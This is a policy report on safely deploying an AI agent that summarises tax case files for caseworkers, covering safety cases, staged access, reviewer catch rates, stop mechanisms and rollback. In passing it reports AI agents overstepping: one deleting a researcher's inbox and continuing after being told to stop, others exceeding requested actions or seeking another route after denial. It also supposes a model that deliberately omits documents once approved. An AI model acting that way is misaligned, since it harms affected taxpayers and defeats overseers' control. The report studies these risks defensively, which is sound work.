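A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Engineers have long written them for aircraft and nuclear plants. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends them for AI because benchmark scores can be used to justify deployment while missing the failures that matter most. *AGENTSAFE* (2025) sketches a safety case for a health-care agent. The case has to demonstrate that the agent can't prescribe treatment without a clinician's approval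 and that only authorized staff can access patient records. Both claims concern limits on the agent and don't depend on the model being well intentioned.

For Version A, the overall claim might be that the agent will not expose a tax record to anyone who isn't entitled to it for the next 90 days, and that bad summaries will cause wrong decisions in fewer than one case in 200. The argument has four parts. The results in the table are invented.

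| Part of the claim | Evidence | Weakest link | What would invalidate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can read only the current case | An assessor tried to open other files and failed | The case system may link the wrong taxpayer | A successful query outside the case, or a new tool |
| Records reach only the vendor and the assigned employee | A trace of every output, and a fake taxpayer whose details should appear nowhere else | The agency can't inspect the vendor's servers | The fake details turn up elsewhere, or the vendor starts keeping data for longer |
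| About 1 percent of summaries leave out something important | 30 failures in 3,000 closed cases | New letters may differ from old ones | A new model, new instructions or a new kind of letter |
| Employees catch at least two-thirds of the bad summaries | A trial in which testers secretly removed documents from summaries | Employees may check less once they trust the agent | Staff cuts that leave less than ten minutes a case |

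The two-thirds figure comes from the test, where 30 failures in 3,000 cases are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1.4 percent. At that rate, employees would have to catch about 65 percent of the bad summaries to keep wrong decisions below 0.5 percent. If they caught only a fifth, about 2,300 taxpayers a year could get a wrong decision, compared with the 1,000 the claim allows.

The employees' check is the weakest part of the argument. It also has to guard against the model deliberately leaving documents out, because a model that did so only after approval would have passed the test on closed cases. Published alignment evaluations play a small part. They might help the agency choose between models, and a bad result on honest reporting would be a reason to stop before running the 3,000 cases.

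*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) warns that traditional safety cases depend on stable designs and known failure modes, which AI agents don't have, and this is why the last column matters. If the vendor replaced the model, the agency would lose its evidence for the third part of the claim and probably for the fourth, because the new model might make mistakes that are harder to spot. The database limits would still hold. The agency could go back to having employees read every letter while it reran the 3,000 cases. Scoring them at ten minutes each would take about 500 hours.

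## Trial operation, human approval and withdrawal of access

Trial operation gives an agency evidence from real work before anyone depends on the agent. It also lets the agency widen the agent's access in steps small enough to undo.

### Six stages of access

The table shows one possible sequence for the invented tax agent. The thresholds are illustrative.

| Stage | What the agent does | Evidence needed to move on | Reason to stop or go back |
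|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic records | Works on invented taxpayers and letters | Every attempt to open another file fails, and staff can shut the agent down | An attack gets a record out |
| Copies of past cases | Summarises 3,000 closed cases on an isolated system | No more than 1 percent of summaries leave out something important | The agent opens a file outside its case |
| Live reading with no effect | Summarises current letters, but caseworkers don't see the results | The error rate is close to the one for past cases | A record leaves the test, or errors are clearly more common |
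| Drafts for staff | Writes summaries and proposes holds, which employees check | Employees catch two-thirds of planted errors, and 3,000 proposed holds include no wrong ones | The catch rate falls, or staff cuts shorten the checks |
| Reversible writes | Places up to ten holds an hour, which lapse after five working days | No more than 20 wrong holds in a year, all lifted on time | Five wrong holds in a month, or one that staff can't lift |
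| Wider writes | Releases some refunds | Not applicable | Any payment to the wrong account |

Synthetic records are the right place for destructive tests because testers can attack the agent, delete whole tables and cut off its access halfway through a task without delaying anyone's refund. But synthetic records contain only the problems that their creators thought to include. Real mail includes faint photocopies, sisters who share an address and an initial, and forty pages of divorce papers with one relevant sentence. Tests on synthetic letters can't show how common these problems are, or whether a tired employee will check the agent's summary.

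Copies of closed cases are more realistic, and each comes with a decision to compare against, but that decision may be wrong. The case of an honest filer who gave up after the second letter may look like unresolved fraud, so testers should score the summaries against the original letters rather than the outcome. The copies are also a second set of tax records that the agency has to protect and then delete.

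In what engineers call shadow operation, the agent reads live cases but has no effect on decisions. This can reveal problems that old cases don't contain, such as a new tax form or a new kind of scam. But the agent reads real people's files without helping with their cases, and a leak would expose those people as badly as in normal use. The agency would also find it harder to argue that a caseworker needed the agent to open the file. Sampling reduces the exposure. At 50 letters a day for 60 working days, the agent would read 3,000 cases spread over the filing season, compared with 48,000 if it read everything.

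#### A British trial of case summaries

A 2024 trial in Britain tested a tool at the drafts stage. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a language model that summarised interview transcripts for officials who decide asylum claims. The model wasn't an agent, but its task was much like Version A's. In two eight-week phases, one group of officials used the summaries and a smaller group worked without them. Those with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32 percent) faster on average, and a sample of decisions showed similar quality in both groups.

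Technical specialists had read every summary beforehand and removed the 9 percent that were inaccurate or incomplete. This protected the applicants but prevented the trial from measuring whether officials would notice a bad summary. At the same error rate, Version A would produce 18,000 bad summaries a year.

Some users said they saved little time because the summaries didn't show where in the transcript each point came from. The Home Office recommended fixing the tool's limitations before a full rollout, monitoring it continuously at first and evaluating it again after deployment. It had not put the tool into operational use by 20 April 2026, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*.

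The planted-error trial in the tax agency's safety case would fill the gap in the British one. Testers would tell the employee about each missing document after the decision but before it took effect. If employees caught 200 of 300 planted errors, their true catch rate would probably be between 61 and 72 percent.

#### Deciding when to go back

The agency should set its triggers before the trial begins, because a manager whose backlog is shrinking will be reluctant to switch the agent off. Suppose employees thoroughly check 200 randomly chosen summaries a week, which takes about 33 hours. If 1 percent of summaries are normally bad, they would find two in an average week. If the agency sent the agent back a stage whenever they found six or more, it would have a false alarm about once every 60 weeks. If the error rate tripled, employees would have a slightly better than even chance of finding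 at least six in the first week. Each further week that the change went undetected would add about 80 bad summaries to the usual 40.

An agency doesn't have to reach the last stage. A year of accurate holds is weak evidence for letting the agent release refunds, because a wrong hold can be reversed, while money sent to a thief may never be recovered.

### The time it takes to check 200,000 cases

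Checking every case for five minutes would take a million minutes a year, or about 16,700 hours. With 1,750 working hours per employee, the options look like this:

| Time per case | Hours a year | Full-time staff | What the employee can realistically do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 33,300 | 19 | Read the letter and enclosures and check the main records |
| 5 minutes | 16,700 | 9 or 10 | Read a short letter and skim the enclosures |
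| 2 minutes | 6,700 | 4 | Read the summary and glance at the letter |
| 30 seconds | 1,700 | 1 | Read the summary and click |

A reviewer who spends five minutes on each case gets through 84 in a seven-hour day. If 1 percent of the summaries are bad, the reviewer sees fewer than one bad summary a day on average, and could easily start skimming.

The agency could divide the same 16,700 hours unevenly, for example by allowing eight minutes for the half of cases in which the employee is about to keep a refund on hold and two minutes for the rest. This would better protect honest filers against a missing document, but a thief whose letter tricked the agent into writing a favourable summary would face only the two-minute check.

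### How well people catch an agent's mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. Approval fatigue instead arises when people have to click "approve" over and over and stop paying close attention, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest recent experiment on approving an agent's actions. A research vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers work with a coding agent, and partway through each session it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6 percent of these commands overall, but the rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An employee who checked 12 tax cases an hour would reach the 50th in the early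 afternoon.

An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands, and the testers stopped only six of those it let through. Anthropic was arguing for its own product, and the testers had little reason to care because the code wasn't theirs. Customers in ordinary use still approve 97 percent of permission requests, but they reject 39 percent of the plans the agent proposes, perhaps because it is easier to form an opinion about a plan than about a command.

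People without a technical background also approve many agent actions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people supervise a simulated assistant for a day of email and travel. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve or refuse every action took about eight seconds per decision and allowed those seven actions 40 percent of the time, or 32 percent if a fairly harmless phone call to the airport is excluded. Twelve of the 34 let the assistant read recent bank transactions, which no task required.

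Asking less often didn't make people more careful in this study. Another group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask me" for 81 percent of the rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The comparison isn't exact, because people who chose "never" for a category didn't see requests in that category.

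#### Showing people better evidence

Part of the problem is what people see when they approve a request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that asks to send a file to an approved auditor. The request looks fine, but the agent built the file from invoice details that the user had said not to share. In the study, 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

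| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The user's original limits and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated and linked to evidence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Better evidence more than halved unsafe approvals but doubled the review time. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Even with the best display, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests in a session of about 20 minutes.

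For Version A, the equivalent display would list every enclosure beside the summary, mark any that the summary didn't mention, and link each statement to a page. Ordinary software can make the list by counting the items in the envelope, so the list wouldn't depend on the model's output.

#### Would trained officials do better?

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, and four without. Many of the nine used online workers on tasks they knew nothing about. The evidence of bias was much weaker or absent when experts did something close to their real job, so a fraud caseworker may well be more alert than a paid tester.

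Working conditions can undo that advantage. In an experiment with 2,784 people, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), participants were less likely to correct an AI system's errors when doing so took extra effort. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines Avola, a Dutch tool that recommends whether someone should get benefits. Caseworkers make the final decision, but a staff member said that those who disagree with Avola may have to write a justification for quality-assurance staff. This gives a caseworker who is behind schedule a reason to agree. The tax agency could avoid this by requiring staff to write a one-sentence reason, based on the taxpayer's own documents, whether they agree or disagree with the agent.

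People can catch AI errors when they read the output carefully. A participant in *Fault Lines* (2026), a study of AI in the British public sector, described a social worker who used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment. The summary had a completely different meaning from the original, and she found out only because she read it.

### Can agencies keep a person in the loop?

The IRS says that people will keep "making judgments" in its fraud-case pilot and it will expand the tool once it is "tested and proven to be successful". FedScoop's account doesn't specify what would count as success or how long an employee would have for each case.

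In October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, called a human in the loop "untenable." "We just don't have the resources anymore," he said, according to Will. He wants agents to do the work and then report back. *USDA's Staffing Cuts Detailed* (Clayton, 2025) reported that the department went from 110,384 employees to 90,078 by mid-June 2025.

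The IRS faces a similar shortage after its own cuts, and GAO found that the agency had no plan to address gaps in its AI skills. If the IRS assigns too few people to the pilot, its employees will approve cases without properly reviewing them. The result will be close to what Rojas proposes, but without the safeguards he wants in exchange.

Rojas would give agents "minimal privileges, minimal role" and let them run on their own only if the agency had a good risk management framework, had analysed its networks and had a buffer zone between those networks and the outside. He would also monitor the networks and tools continuously. These measures would help to contain a leak, but they wouldn't show that a summary of a farmer's application had left out a page.

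Other officials at the same event had different priorities:

- Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection favours keeping people in the loop, and compared deploying AI to giving a child a gun, in that the adult is still responsible for what happens.
- The National Nuclear Security Administration uses only specific models and monitors them continuously, so that it can trust what they produce.
- The National Institutes of Health is building shared infrastructure to apply data and spending rules to its AI tools.
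- The Library of Congress runs experiments in a sandbox and limits their number to what its staff can support.

The Library's approach is the easiest to defend for sensitive records because it ties the pace of deployment to the staff available to supervise it. An agency with enough staff to check 40,000 cases properly could give the AI agent that many and handle the rest as before.

Agencies can also save human attention for decisions that need it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an Anthropic figure that running a coding agent inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the agent can access, cut permission requests by 84 percent. Version A's five fixed queries similarly remove the need to approve each look-up, so employees can spend their time on the summary. This works only if the agency has set the limits correctly.

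An agency could add an automated reviewer, such as a second model that compares each letter with its summary and flags missing documents. It wouldn't get tired, but both models may miss the same things, and a letter written to mislead one might mislead both. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### What must work before launch

A deployment is a trial only if the agency can withdraw the agent's access. The agency should test the following arrangements on synthetic records first, and repeat the tests after launch.

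#### Stopping the agent

The stop mechanism has to work outside the model. Yan describes how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and continued when she told it to stop.

Each Version A credential covers one case and expires after 15 minutes. Once the agency stops issuing them, the agent can finish only the cases it already has open. With longer-lived credentials, the database would also have to check at every query whether the credential had been revoked.

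The agency should also shut down the software that runs the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, reports that agents look for another route when someone denies them permission, and an agent that has just lost its credential might do the same. The agency should therefore test the shutdown while the agent is partway through a busy queue. Staff shut the agent down, and someone who doesn't run it checks the database's log for the time of the last query. Any caseworker should be able to stop the agent, but only the official who accepted the risk should be able to restart it.

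When an agency withdraws an agent, staff have to take over its work. If Version A saved 23 minutes a case, as the asylum tool did, staff would need about 3,100 extra hours to cover two weeks without it, equivalent to 44 people working full time for those two weeks. An agency that has already cut those jobs will be under great pressure to leave a faulty agent running.

#### Restoring what it changed

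Restoring last night's backup would erase a day of employees' work along with the agent's mistakes. To avoid this, the agency needs a list of every record the agent's account has changed since a given time, with the old and new values. It also needs to know whether an employee has since edited each record, because an automatic restoration could overwrite a correction. Staff can rehearse the process by having the agent place 100 holds on invented taxpayers, editing 20 of those records by hand, then trying to undo only the agent's changes.

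Decisions based on Version A's summaries may need correcting too. If the agency discovers that a model update two weeks ago made the summaries worse, it has to find the 8,000 cases involved and review them. At ten minutes each, that takes about 1,300 hours. The agency can find the cases only if each case file records which version of the agent wrote the summary.

#### Logs that an outsider can read

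An inspector general should be able to reconstruct a case without help from the vendor or the team that runs the agent. To do so, the inspector general needs the queries, the agent's version, the summary, the employee's decision and the time the employee spent on it, all in a format that ordinary software can open. Even independent logs don't reveal everything. The monitor that Hossain and colleagues built doesn't rely on the agent's own description of what it did, but it still missed about 11 percent of violations in their tests.

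#### Letting people find out what the agent left out

A taxpayer can't object to an omission she doesn't know about. The IRS's Taxpayer Bill of Rights includes a right to provide documents in response to IRS actions and to have them considered promptly and fairly. Kerry Thornhill's Contestability leaves open whether an identity check on a refund counts as such an action.

In Thornhill's example, the summary leaves out the letter from the filer's employer. The agency could easily fix this by using its decision letter to list the documents it received, identify the ones the employee opened, and disclose that software prepared the case. The filer would then see that nobody had opened her employer's letter. A list of the documents someone sent in reveals nothing about the fraud filters, which should ease any worry about teaching fraudsters how the agency works.

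In Britain, asylum applicants aren't told that officials will use AI on their claims, and they don't see its output, according to a legal opinion reported by EIN, an immigration-law information service. Open Rights Group (2026), which campaigns on digital rights, says that caseworkers don't have to check the output against the original material. If a summary left out a crucial detail from an interview, the applicant would therefore have to rely on an individual official's diligence to catch the omission.

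The person who handles an objection should read the original documents. Axios reports that the IRS's Salesforce agents, which summarise cases, are also for staff in its Office of Appeals and Taxpayer Advocate, so it can't be assumed that those staff will read the originals. If the second office relied on a summary from a similar model, the employer's letter could be left out again.
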